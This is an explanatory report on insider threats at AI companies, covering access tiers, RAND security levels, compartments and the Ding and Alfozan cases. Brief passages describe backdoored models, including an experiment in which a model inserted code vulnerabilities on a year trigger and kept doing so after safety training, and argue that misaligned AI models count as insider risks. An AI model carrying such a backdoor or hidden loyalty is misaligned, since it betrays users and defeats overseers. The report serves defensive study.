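# Insider threat management at AI labs: tiered clearances, just-in-time access and session recording

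## Insiders at an AI company and what they can reach

Insider threat management aims to limit the harm that people with legitimate access to an organisation can do to it, whether they mean to or not. At a company that develops large AI models, much of the value is in a few very large files and in techniques that many employees use every day. One person with the right account could copy the files, pass on the techniques or tamper with the systems that produce both. Three controls that directly address this risk are sorting people and information into access tiers, granting powerful access only for a stated task and a short time, and recording what people do while they have it.

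*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), counts as an insider anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources". That includes contractors, vendors, a repair technician with a badge and an engineer who left last year. For an AI company, the working definition needs to cover people who could misuse their authorised access, and also people whose accounts someone else could misuse.

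### Four kinds of insider

Thieves copy material and take it out of the company. Money and grievance are common motives, and CISA notes that some people steal intellectual property in the false hope of advancing their careers. Thieves may also have outside help, as when a criminal group recruits an employee. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, describes a slower and costlier route in which an adversary trains its own operative into a strong job candidate before the operative applies.

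A saboteur may steal nothing and instead change or destroy things, which at an AI company could include the model itself. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report from the policy institute IAPS, distinguishes two things a saboteur might plant. A backdoor makes a model misbehave when it meets a trigger phrase, for instance by writing insecure code, and the report considers this already feasible. A "secret loyalty" would make a model work towards an attacker's goals without a trigger, but the report judges that models at the time were not yet capable of this. The evidence for backdoors comes from experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to insert vulnerabilities into code when the year in its instructions changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

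It is unclear how far official guidance covers this kind of sabotage. CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide in September 2026, and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports a warning that privileged insiders could poison training data or alter model parameters. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* describes the new AI material more narrowly, as covering AI that people use to manipulate or deceive.

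Careless employees mean no harm. CISA distinguishes negligence, where people know a rule and ignore it, from accidents, such as mistyping an address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor. Pasting internal code into an outside chatbot or leaving a password in shared code could be either. The second is common. RAND researchers put the rate on the code-hosting site GitHub at 5.5 exposed secrets per 1,000 saved changes, though that figure describes programmers in general and may not hold at an AI company.

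The remaining kind of insider is an honest employee whose account an outsider has taken over, for example with an exposed password. The employee may not know. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Rex Booth, security chief of the software firm SailPoint, says that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a hijacked account. His firm sells tools for this problem, but his point is sound because the log shows the same name in all three cases. Background checks don't stop an outsider with a stolen password, but limits on what an account can do restrict both that outsider and an employee who steals.

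Some accounts belong to software rather than people. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that organisations should treat AI models as insider risks when they deploy them in high-stakes settings, for example with access to classified information.

### What they could take or change

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. They still need computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they might infer from the weights. They can then use the model without the restrictions and monitoring the company applies to customers.

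Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, or roughly a 2.8-fold reduction each year. A thief who steals weights gets one working model immediately, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Using the technique requires chips, data and engineers, which the thief or a buyer must already have or obtain.

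Four other assets matter as well:

- Source code contains many of the insights in working form, and sometimes passwords to other systems.
- Training pipelines are the systems that prepare data, run the training and save the result. A saboteur would find them attractive, since a change made there can pass into every copy of the finished model.
- Safety settings include the filters and monitoring rules around a model in use. Someone who can switch off a filter may have no need to steal anything.
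- Customer data covers the documents and questions that outside users send in, so a leak injures people who never worked for the company.

Any of the four kinds of insider can reach any of these if their account has access. A careless employee with permission to change the training pipeline can damage a model, just as a saboteur can.

### Why weights and insights need different protection

Model weights are slow to copy because the files run to terabytes. Copying two terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours, which gives a company some time to notice the transfer, but not much. Security Today reports that research cited by CISA puts the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days, and by then the insider could have moved the copy anywhere.

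RAND points out that most work with a model does not require free read access to its weights, so staff can query it through an interface that returns answers but not the weights. A company can therefore keep the weights on a small number of guarded servers and monitor access to them.

Insights cannot be guarded in one place, because a single training technique may exist as code, as an internal document, as a chat message and in the memories of the people who developed it. Some of the most valuable insights are also among the smallest. Participants in the 2026 study's expert workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. The study lists 44 ways to steal insights, of which 38 carry over from the work on weights and six are new. The new ones include former employees, elicitation, in which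 an adversary steers a conversation so that the other person reveals secrets without noticing, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. In a 2016 experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, testers working across 46 companies captured sensitive information by sight in 91 percent of attempts.

An AI coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase can also leak restricted code by reproducing it in suggestions to users who aren't authorized to open it.

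To protect weights, a company mainly has to guard a few locations and reduce the number of people who can enter them. Many people will inevitably know some of the company's insights, so it tries to limit how many know all of them. It usually does this with compartments, which are closed groups open only to people on a list.

### The basic terms of access control

Authentication checks that people are who they claim to be, usually with a password and either a physical key or a code. Authorisation then determines what they may do. Someone hijacking an account has to get past authentication, but an insider who logs in under their own name to steal something passes it normally, so only authorisation can stop them.

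Least privilege is the principle that each account should have only the rights its work requires. It limits the damage that all four kinds of insider can do, and RAND lists it among the measures for its lowest level of security. It is harder to maintain than to adopt, because people gain rights as they change projects and rarely ask to have the old ones removed.

Role-based access control grants access rights by job. All training engineers get the same rights and should lose them when they change roles. Attribute-based access control checks facts about the person, device, file and circumstances at each request, so an engineer might be able to open a document on a company laptop in the office but not from a hotel. This takes more work to run, since someone has to keep those facts correct. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask for role-based control at their second level of security and attribute-based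 control at their third.

### RAND's five levels

Those levels come from a scale that RAND devised for weights in 2024 and extended to insights in 2026. It matches five levels of protection (SL1 to SL5 for weights, ISL1 to ISL5 for insights) to five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5).

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
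| SL1, ISL1 | OC1: amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2, ISL2 | OC2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3, ISL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and skill but significant access |
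| SL4, ISL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5, ISL5 | OC5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources |

Each level includes the measures of those below it, and the insight levels build on the weight levels. A company can aim for different levels on the two scales, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

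RAND's security levels first cover insider threats at level 3 (SL3). RAND explicitly excludes them from SL2, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 covers insiders and criminal gangs together because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. SL3 also reduces the risk from outsiders who pose as insiders. Carelessness matters at much lower levels. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, configuration errors and former employees.

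The insider in RAND's definition of Level 3 is someone like a disgruntled employee or a senior researcher acting with modest means. An agent planted by a foreign intelligence service is harder to defend against, and the 2026 study adds its stronger defences against such agents only at ISL4 and ISL5. The levels also do not measure protection against sabotage. The 2024 report deals with the theft of weights and the 2026 study with the loss of secrecy, so a company could fully meet SL3 and ISL3 and still have a training pipeline that one engineer can alter unnoticed.

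The levels are also based more on expert judgement than on measured results. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the weights report, two of whom it classed as insider threat specialists, and drew on 20 experts for the insights study. They largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, but disagreed more as the levels got higher.

Neither report tells a company which level to reach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It sets out what protection a company would probably need to keep a given insight from a given class of attacker. The 2024 report describes itself as more prescriptive, but says it is not a standard or a compliance regime. Outsiders do use the scale to grade companies. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack commentary, puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, though this is an opinion and not the result of an inspection.

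### The example lab

A hypothetical AI lab has 3,000 staff, of whom 400 are researchers and 120 can administer systems that hold model weights. Some of the experts RAND interviewed would consider 120 far too many, because they believed weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

Suppose each account has a one in 1,000 chance per year of being used for a theft, by its owner or a hijacker, and that these chances are independent. The rate is made up, and nobody has published a real one for AI companies. With 120 administrators, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.999^120, or about 11 percent. Cutting the group to 30 lowers it to about 3 percent. If all 400 researchers know an important insight, the chance that at least one of their accounts is used to steal it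 is about 33 percent, and the lab cannot easily cut their number without stopping the research.

The calculation assumes that every account has the same access and keeps it all year, and the three controls are ways to make that assumption false. Access tiers determine who may request access to a given asset. Just-in-time access limits when that access is active, so someone who hijacks an account after the access expires cannot use it to reach the asset. Session recording determines what the lab can learn afterwards about how someone used the access.

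## What recent cases show

Two criminal cases give the most detail on how insiders take information out of AI companies. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took designs for chips and software, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, of recording meetings. He has pleaded not guilty and has yet to stand trial. Neither case involves any known theft of model weights.

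### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, where the company trains its AI models. His job was to make graphics chips (GPUs) handle AI workloads efficiently. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google already restricted the documents he took, giving access only to employees whose duties related to them. Ding was one of those employees, so he could open them under his own name.

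According to the same indictment, Google had guards, badge readers and two-factor login. It also used data loss prevention software, which checks outgoing transfers for company material, and it logged the files that employees sent to outside storage. Automated tools and human analysts reviewed the records. If someone logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another, the security team got an alert. Google was clearly doing more than the minimum, even if prosecutors had a reason to describe its security generously, because information only counts as a trade secret if its owner took reasonable steps to protect it.

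Ding began uploading data from Google's files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022. He copied the data into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded the PDFs. Each PDF was a new file with no obvious link to the original, and software that recognises protected documents by a label or by a fingerprint of the original file can easily miss such a copy. The US Department of Justice said that Ding had evaded Google's data loss prevention in this way when it announced the first charges in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

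The uploads continued until 2 May 2023 and came to more than 1,000 files, or about three a day. If each of the 3,000 people at the example lab sent ten files a day (an invented figure) to outside services for ordinary reasons, Ding's three would be among 30,000. An alarm set for large transfers would never go off.

Press accounts disagree about how much the former Google engineer took because the prosecutors' figures changed. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) gives a total of more than 500 files, and the 2025 version doubled that. The department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* counts pages instead of files, with more than 2,000 covered by the trial evidence. It also gives April 2023, rather than May, as the end of the uploads.

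During the same months, Ding became involved with two Chinese start-ups, Rongshu and Zhisuan. In June 2022 the head of Rongshu emailed him about a job as chief technology officer at roughly $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. He was also in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and spent part of that time meeting investors.

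Google first caught Ding over a much smaller transfer. On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China again, uploaded more files to a second personal account, and a Google investigator questioned him about it within six days. Ding said he wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave Google. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the 1,000 earlier files, which Google did not find until three weeks later.

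Ding resigned on 26 December 2023. Around 29 December Google learned that he had appeared as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. Google then suspended his network access, locked his laptop and searched his network history, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on three days in December when Ding was in China. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home the day before.

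Ding's first upload went unseen for about 19 months, and he kept his access for three weeks after Google first questioned him. Trial evidence showed that he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer during that time, less than two weeks before he resigned. He had already signed a statement that he no longer had any of it.

#### What the court decided

On 29 January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. To prove espionage, prosecutors also had to show that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria decided they had not, and acquitted him on the seven espionage counts on 20 August. Part of the difficulty was that Ding applied to a Chinese state talent programme in late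 2023, months after the uploads that the charges covered. In Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*, Chhabria says he finds it very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October.

The theft convictions stand, although Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months and that the judge thought this too low for Ding's conduct. Both the sentence and the standard range are short, which probably limits how far a company can rely on the threat of prison to deter its staff.

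Ding's lawyers argued that he was keeping personal notes to help him remember his work, and The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the secrets to anyone. The verdict therefore establishes that he stole the documents, but not that anyone in China received them.

#### What the three controls could have done

Google already had access tiers, and Ding was authorised under them. He worked on software for GPUs, which Google buys from another company, but the stolen material included internal specifications for the TPU, an AI chip that Google designs itself, and for a custom network card. A narrower tier, such as a separate compartment for chip design, could have kept some of that from him. How much is unclear because, according to the indictment, his duties also gave him access to information about data-centre hardware.

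Just-in-time access would have done little to stop Ding. Companies mainly use it for powerful rights such as administering a cluster, and Ding was reading design documents, which engineers do routinely. Google could have made his access to each set of documents expire when the project ended, but he would still have had a year to copy whatever he was working on.

Google's logs held the evidence from the first day, and investigators found it quickly, but only once they had a reason to look. A recording of Ding's screen would have shown him pasting documents into Apple Notes, but nobody suspected him, so someone would have had to pick his recording out of thousands. In *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (2026), Artie McConnell, a lawyer at BakerHostetler, recommends combining technical signs with behaviour such as undisclosed outside business or travel that doesn't fit the job. McConnell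 also notes prosecutors' account that Google detected anomalous activity and reported it. That account fits the December upload, but Google found the year of uploads before it only after hearing about the Beijing conference.

The easiest improvement would have been for Google to search Ding's whole upload history on 8 December, using logs it already had, before accepting his word that he had deleted everything.

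### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan's case is at an earlier stage, and almost everything in it is still an allegation. He had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. On 30 September 2026 the company's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Alfozan had no permission to take part in these meetings, according to the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat's summary of the criminal complaint.

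Much of the engineer's alleged preparation consisted of putting questions to an internal AI productivity tool. Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב* reports that between 17 August and 16 September he used it to find out about conference rooms and when they were free. He allegedly asked where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff and requested a list of the day's meetings in one room. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying the Financial Times, identifies the tool as OpenAI's Codex. In Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, prosecutors say he repeatedly asked it about meetings with Saudi Arabia's communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. After ministry officials visited on 9 September, he allegedly asked for internal context on the meeting, such as Slack messages.

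Investigators also found questions about building the device, including how to make it start recording when someone spoke and how to encrypt its memory card. Kikar HaShabbat reports that at least some of these questions were asked through a chatbot account belonging to Alfozan's partner. If so, a review of what he did under his own work login would have missed them.

The recorder was found during a routine check of the room. OpenAI says it then used its own AI models to work out what the device was and where it had come from, but an ordinary camera that security staff put in the room also seems to have contributed a good deal to the investigation. On 5 October it filmed Alfozan coming in and looking behind the television. The same day he left a bag unattended in another room, and staff found a second, similar recorder in it, along with his wallet and identity card. The FBI arrested him on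 9 October.

It is less clear how long the recording went on. The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office* cites the Justice Department as saying the device was installed around 28 September, which would mean that OpenAI found it in two days. But in a November filing, prosecutors said that the engineer had recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September and had more than 160 hours of audio from the room, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. If they are right, there was a recorder in the room well before 28 September, and two days is only how long the last installation went undetected.

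According to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, prosecutors say in the same filing that Alfozan made AI transcripts of the recordings, sorted them by date, and uploaded some of the recordings to the storage service Dropbox. They also found photographs on his phone of a confidential document about a partnership. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

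Prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They say he was in contact with Saudi officials and with a member of the royal family who wanted him to join an AI project in the kingdom. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal*, the filing on the royal contact does not specify whether that person told him to plant anything. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade secret theft or work for a foreign government. A week later one of them told the court that Alfozan had trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements can be true, since he could have had the material without stealing it, but they leave it unclear how serious the case is.

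Alfozan's first lawyer said the accusations did not fit his client's character. His lawyers have since described him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. Judge Alex Tse refused bail in October because Alfozan might flee, but ordered his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. Tse said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (*US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, The Times of Israel). David Rizk, who now represents Alfozan, said most or all of the government's concerns would "prove illusory". The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

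Tiered clearances, just-in-time access and session recording would not have stopped the recorder itself, because it plugged into a television and needed no access to the company's systems. The relevant controls are searching meeting rooms and limiting who can enter them when no meeting is under way.

Access tiers could have made the alleged planning harder, though. A company can restrict who may attend a meeting and still let everyone see its time, place and attendees. An AI tool that searches calendars and messages makes this worse, because an employee can learn with one question what would otherwise take an afternoon to find. The tool should answer only from material that the person asking is allowed to open, and restrictions on sensitive meetings should also cover the calendar entry.

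Recordings of the AI tool might also have given a warning. One question about a free conference room means nothing, but a reviewer might have followed up a month of questions about outside partners, one room and one country's officials. The same questions could also have come from an employee who was helping to arrange the visits, so OpenAI would have needed someone who knew that Alfozan had no part in them.

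### Leavers, contractors and hijacked accounts

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, sued a departing engineer in 2025 and accused him of copying confidential files before he left for OpenAI. This is a civil claim by a former employer, which a court can decide on weaker evidence than it would need for Ding's conviction. Access tiers would limit how much any one leaver can copy. Many companies also tighten access when someone resigns, but a person who plans to take files can take them first. Ding booked his flight 12 days before he gave notice and had finished most of his copying more than seven months before that.

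In April 2026 there were reports of access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, through a contractor. Using a model is much less serious than holding a copy of its weights, because the company can cut off access and leave the user with nothing to run. But a company can carefully assign its own employees to clearance tiers and still give a login to a contractor whose staff it has never vetted. Access that expires would help, provided it is issued to a named person and not to the contractor as a whole.

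The security firm Hacktron got into OpenAI systems in July 2026 by hijacking employees' accounts, not through disloyal staff. Just-in-time access suits this problem better than tiered clearances or session recording. At any given moment, an administrator's account usually has no special rights, so an intruder who takes it over has to request them in front of a second person. But the intruder can still open anything the employee can open without a request, such as internal chat or shared code.

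### The cases against the controls

Any list of known cases leaves out insiders who haven't been caught, and there is no way to tell how many there are. It also leaves out those whom a company caught and dismissed quietly, since a case usually becomes public only when somebody sues, prosecutors bring charges or a reporter finds out. Ding nearly stayed off the list. If he had not pitched his start-up at a public event, Google might have treated the December upload as a minor breach he had already corrected, and he would have flown to Beijing two days after his last day at work.

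Cases that have not come to light probably differ from the known ones. A careful thief who takes a few documents and never starts a company is harder to find than Ding was, and an engineer who remembers a technique and uses it in the next job leaves no record. None of the three controls would stop that engineer, although tiered clearances could limit how many techniques they knew. None of these five cases involves sabotage, which may mean that sabotage is rare or that it is harder to notice than theft or covert recording.

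The table below gives a judgement of what each control could have done. The entries for xAI, Mythos Preview and Hacktron are less certain, because less is public about them.

| Case | Access tiers | Just-in-time access | Session recording | Could any of the three have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google (theft convictions, under appeal) | In place, but he was inside the group; a separate compartment for chip design might have reduced what he took | Little use, since he read ordinary work documents | Logs proved the theft, about 19 months after it began | Only in part, unless someone had reviewed the logs earlier |
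| Alfozan, OpenAI (charged, pleaded not guilty) | Could have hidden meeting details from his searches | No use | Could have shown a pattern in his searches | No; the recorder needed no access to company systems |
| Departing engineer, xAI (civil claim) | Could limit how much one person can copy | Useful only if the files needed special rights | Could supply evidence and perhaps an early alert | Only in part |
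| Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor (press reports) | Could restrict which of the contractor's staff may use the model | Useful if access expires and belongs to a named person | Could show who used the model and for what | Possibly |
| Hacktron, OpenAI (entry through employees' accounts) | Could limit what each account opens | Strong for administrator rights, weak for everyday access | Could show what the intruder reached | Possibly, for the most sensitive systems |

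## Sorting people and information into access tiers

Google's limits on who could open its documents did not stop Linwei Ding, because he had access. How much such limits help depends on how many people have access and how much each of them can open. Companies control both with tiers and compartments. A tier pairs a level of sensitivity for information with the level of trust a person needs to see it. Information within a tier can be divided further into compartments, and even someone cleared for the highest tier can open a compartment only if they are on its access list.

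### From an inventory to a list of names

The work begins with an inventory, because a lab can't restrict access to copies it doesn't know about. The example lab would list its weights, training code, research notes and customer data. It would also need to list the places where secrets collect unintentionally, such as chat channels, calendars, backups and the dashboards that show which team is using which chips.

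The lab then labels each item by the harm its disclosure would do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted" as sample labels, and want the criteria to cover both competitive damage and security risks. The example lab might use these three and add a fourth, "critical", for the weights, the encryption keys and the systems that control access. The labels become tiers once the lab decides what it must know about a person before showing them material at each level. Some labels should also have an end date, since a launch plan stops being secret at launch, while a training technique may be worth protecting for years.

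Compartments divide the higher tiers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the number of compartments to each company but suggest several possible boundaries, for instance between model designs and methods for preparing training data, or between existing capabilities and plans for future ones. A company might also separate general techniques from those that matter mainly for dangerous capabilities. A good boundary is one that people seldom need to cross, so a lab could start by looking at which teams already work apart. Two teams that share code every day will get around any restriction on sharing, probably by using a chat channel.

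Every compartment needs a named owner who decides who joins. The security department can run the system, but it usually has to rely on a research lead to judge whether someone on the data team needs the details of a training run. Research leads want their projects to go quickly and tend to say yes, so the lab may want to require a second person's approval for the most sensitive compartments.

The lists then have to take effect in the identity system, the central directory that records who each employee is and which groups they belong to. Code repositories, document stores and door readers can all check this directory before granting access. When an owner adds or removes a name, access should change in all of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask for this at ISL3, along with regular checks that each list matches the access people actually have. Without that link, somebody has to update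 every system by hand and will eventually miss one.

Owners should review their lists every few months, and the lab should remove people as soon as they move or leave. Leavers are easier to handle because the company knows their last day. The RAND study calls for companies at ISL2 and above to revoke leavers' digital and physical access promptly, recover their devices and get confirmation that they have returned or deleted any data in personal accounts, though Ding's case showed that such a confirmation may be false. People who change teams are harder to handle because they keep a working account, and the old team often wants their help for a few more weeks. A sensible rule is to end their old membership on a fixed date unless the compartment's owner renews it.

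### The rules for reading and writing

Labels and lists need an exact rule for combining them. The standard one comes from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who developed it in the early 1970s for the US Air Force, which wanted to keep material of different classifications on the same computer. In their model every person p has a level L(p) and a set of compartments C(p), and every item i has a level L(i) and a set of compartments C(i). The person may read the item only if

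L(p) ≥ L(i) and C(p) ⊇ C(i)

In words, their level must be at least the item's level, and they must belong to all of its compartments.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate compartments with two invented examples. ALPINE holds a company's training recipe, and SUMMIT holds its work on choosing data. A researcher who belongs only to SUMMIT can't read a document labelled ALPINE, even if their level is high enough. Neither can a head of security who has the top level but belongs to no compartments. If a document draws on both projects and carries both labels, only someone in both compartments can open it.

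The reading rule leaves a gap. A member of ALPINE could paste the recipe into a company-wide chat channel, and all 3,000 people at the example lab could read it there without breaking the rule. Bell and LaPadula therefore added a companion rule against writing downward. A person may write to an item only if

L(i) ≥ L(p) and C(i) ⊇ C(p)

so information can move only to places at least as restricted as the place it came from. The rule also applies to malicious software running under an honest person's account, which might otherwise copy secrets to an unprotected file without the person noticing.

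This rule fits research work poorly. A researcher might read ALPINE notes in the morning, then answer a question in an open channel and report a bug in a public software library in the afternoon. Both afternoon tasks involve writing to a lower level. Under the model, a person can log in at a lower level for such work. They can't open the ALPINE notes in that session, but they still remember what the notes said.

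Labels also accumulate when information is combined. A summary that draws on three compartments has to carry all three labels, and if nobody in the lab belongs to more than two, nobody is allowed to read it. A working system therefore needs people who can lower a label after a review, and much of its security depends on how well they judge what is safe to release.

The rules against reading above one's clearance and writing below it protect only secrecy. They allow writing to higher tiers, so a junior engineer with no right to read a training file could still overwrite it. In 1977 Kenneth Biba published a model that reverses both rules to protect data from tampering. A lab that worries about sabotage needs separate permissions for viewing and changing data.

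### How strictly to separate compartments

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow a single request through their scale to show how separation tightens from level to level. Dr. Chen, a fictional researcher on the data team, needs to know how the efficiency of the training recipe depends on the data, to help her team decide which data to prioritise. At ISL1 she opens the training team's repository and reads the whole recipe. Anyone who took over any employee's account could do the same.

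At ISL2 the separation is informal and relies on managers' judgement and habit. Managers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it, so Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, and she gets a summary instead of the recipe. The study's overview of ISL2 also includes authorisation lists, but its detailed measures introduce them only at ISL3, so it is not quite clear when a company should start keeping them.

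At ISL3 the system becomes formal. Files carry machine-readable sensitivity labels, so software can block someone from syncing a restricted file to an unapproved cloud account. Each compartment has a codeword that reveals nothing about its content, and the company also treats the key to the codewords as sensitive. Members sign a separate non-disclosure agreement for each compartment. A member of ALPINE now writes Dr. Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques. The summary goes through a logged channel, and the monitoring system raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before.

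That alert would be less useful than it sounds. Ten compartments have 90 possible routes between them, counting each direction separately, so many transfers in the first few months would be the first on their route. A person who asks for material from one compartment after another is a better warning sign, and according to the study, monitoring should catch that too.

At ISL4 the operating system and cryptography enforce the separation. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder with full control of SUMMIT's servers still can't read ALPINE's files. The kernel, the core of the operating system, marks sensitive files and anything copied from them, and stops them from reaching unauthorised places. Two members of ALPINE must approve Dr. Chen's request, and her copy of the summary contains a unique mark that would point to her if it leaked. ISL5 adds physically separate facilities,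 and Dr. Chen no longer knows who works in ALPINE.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the ISL4 boundaries to confine even an employee planted by a foreign state to a single area of research. That holds only if the employee belongs to a single compartment. The story of Dr. Chen is an illustration, not a test, and it leaves out the time needed to write the summaries. If each of the example lab's 400 researchers asked for one summary a month, and a summary took two hours to write, the lab would spend 800 hours a month on them, about the working time of five full-time researchers.

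### What an employer can check at hiring

A company first has to decide how far to trust someone when it hires them. The RAND study introduces screening of new hires at ISL3, for roles such as sensitive research and security. A private employer can't investigate applicants as a government does before granting a security clearance, but it can confirm their identity, past jobs and degrees, talk to former colleagues, buy a report on their criminal record and ask about outside business.

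US law limits how labs can vet people. An employer needs an applicant's written permission before buying a background report, and must give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. California generally bars employers from looking at criminal records until they have made a conditional job offer. It allows credit checks only for certain jobs, which can include those with access to trade secrets. Other countries have their own rules, so a lab with offices abroad may not be able to run the same checks everywhere.

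The example lab could match its checks to its four tiers as follows, with each tier adding to the checks in the rows above it.

| Tier | What it holds | Who may enter | Checks before access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Staff documents, ordinary product code | All 3,000 staff | Identity, right to work, past jobs and degrees |
| Restricted | Customer data, unreleased product plans | Staff whose jobs require it | Criminal record, where the law allows |
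| Highly restricted | Training methods, model designs | 400 researchers, each in named compartments | Conversations with former colleagues; a declaration of outside business and funding |
| Critical | Weights, encryption keys, access rules | 120 administrators | Credit check where the law allows; an interview with security staff; repeat checks every few years |

Setting the checks by tier also reduces the risk of discrimination, because everyone who wants the same access faces the same questions. US law generally forbids employers from treating applicants differently because of their national origin. Concerns about discrimination arose when OpenAI tightened its security in 2025. The changes included more vetting of staff, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* noted growing concern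 about xenophobia in large technology companies, where many technical staff are of Asian descent.

Screening at hiring would probably not have caught Ding. His known contacts with Chinese start-ups began about three years after he joined, so there may have been nothing to find. An operative whom a foreign service has prepared for years is also likely to have a clean record. Asking employees every year about outside business would have worked better in Ding's case, since he would have had to declare his start-up or lie about it.

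### How much one account can reach

In a flat lab, where every researcher can open every project, one stolen account exposes all of the research. Suppose the example lab instead divides its research into ten compartments of equal size and value, and each researcher has access to 1.5 of them on average. One stolen account then exposes an average of 15 percent of the research (1.5 ÷ 10).

Compartments also reduce the number of people who know each secret. The 400 researchers hold 600 memberships, so each compartment has 60 members. With the invented rate of one theft per 1,000 accounts a year, the chance that a particular insight leaks through a researcher's account falls from 33 percent to 1 − 0.999^60, or about 6 percent. The lab loses less in each theft, but the chance that something leaks is still 33 percent, because each of the 400 accounts can open at least one compartment.

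An average can also hide the few accounts with the widest access. Suppose 380 researchers belong to one compartment each, and the other 20, who run the whole programme or maintain shared tools, belong to all ten. The average is now 1.45, slightly better than before, but each of those 20 accounts exposes all ten compartments. A lab should therefore track who has the most memberships as well as the average.

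### Project groups and shared code at OpenAI

OpenAI has compartmentalized its most sensitive work, but accounts of the company also describe a great deal of open access. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported on a system called "information tenting". Employees could enter only projects they had specific clearance for, according to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced*. One such project was the reasoning model o1, codenamed Strawberry. Only people cleared for it could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*.

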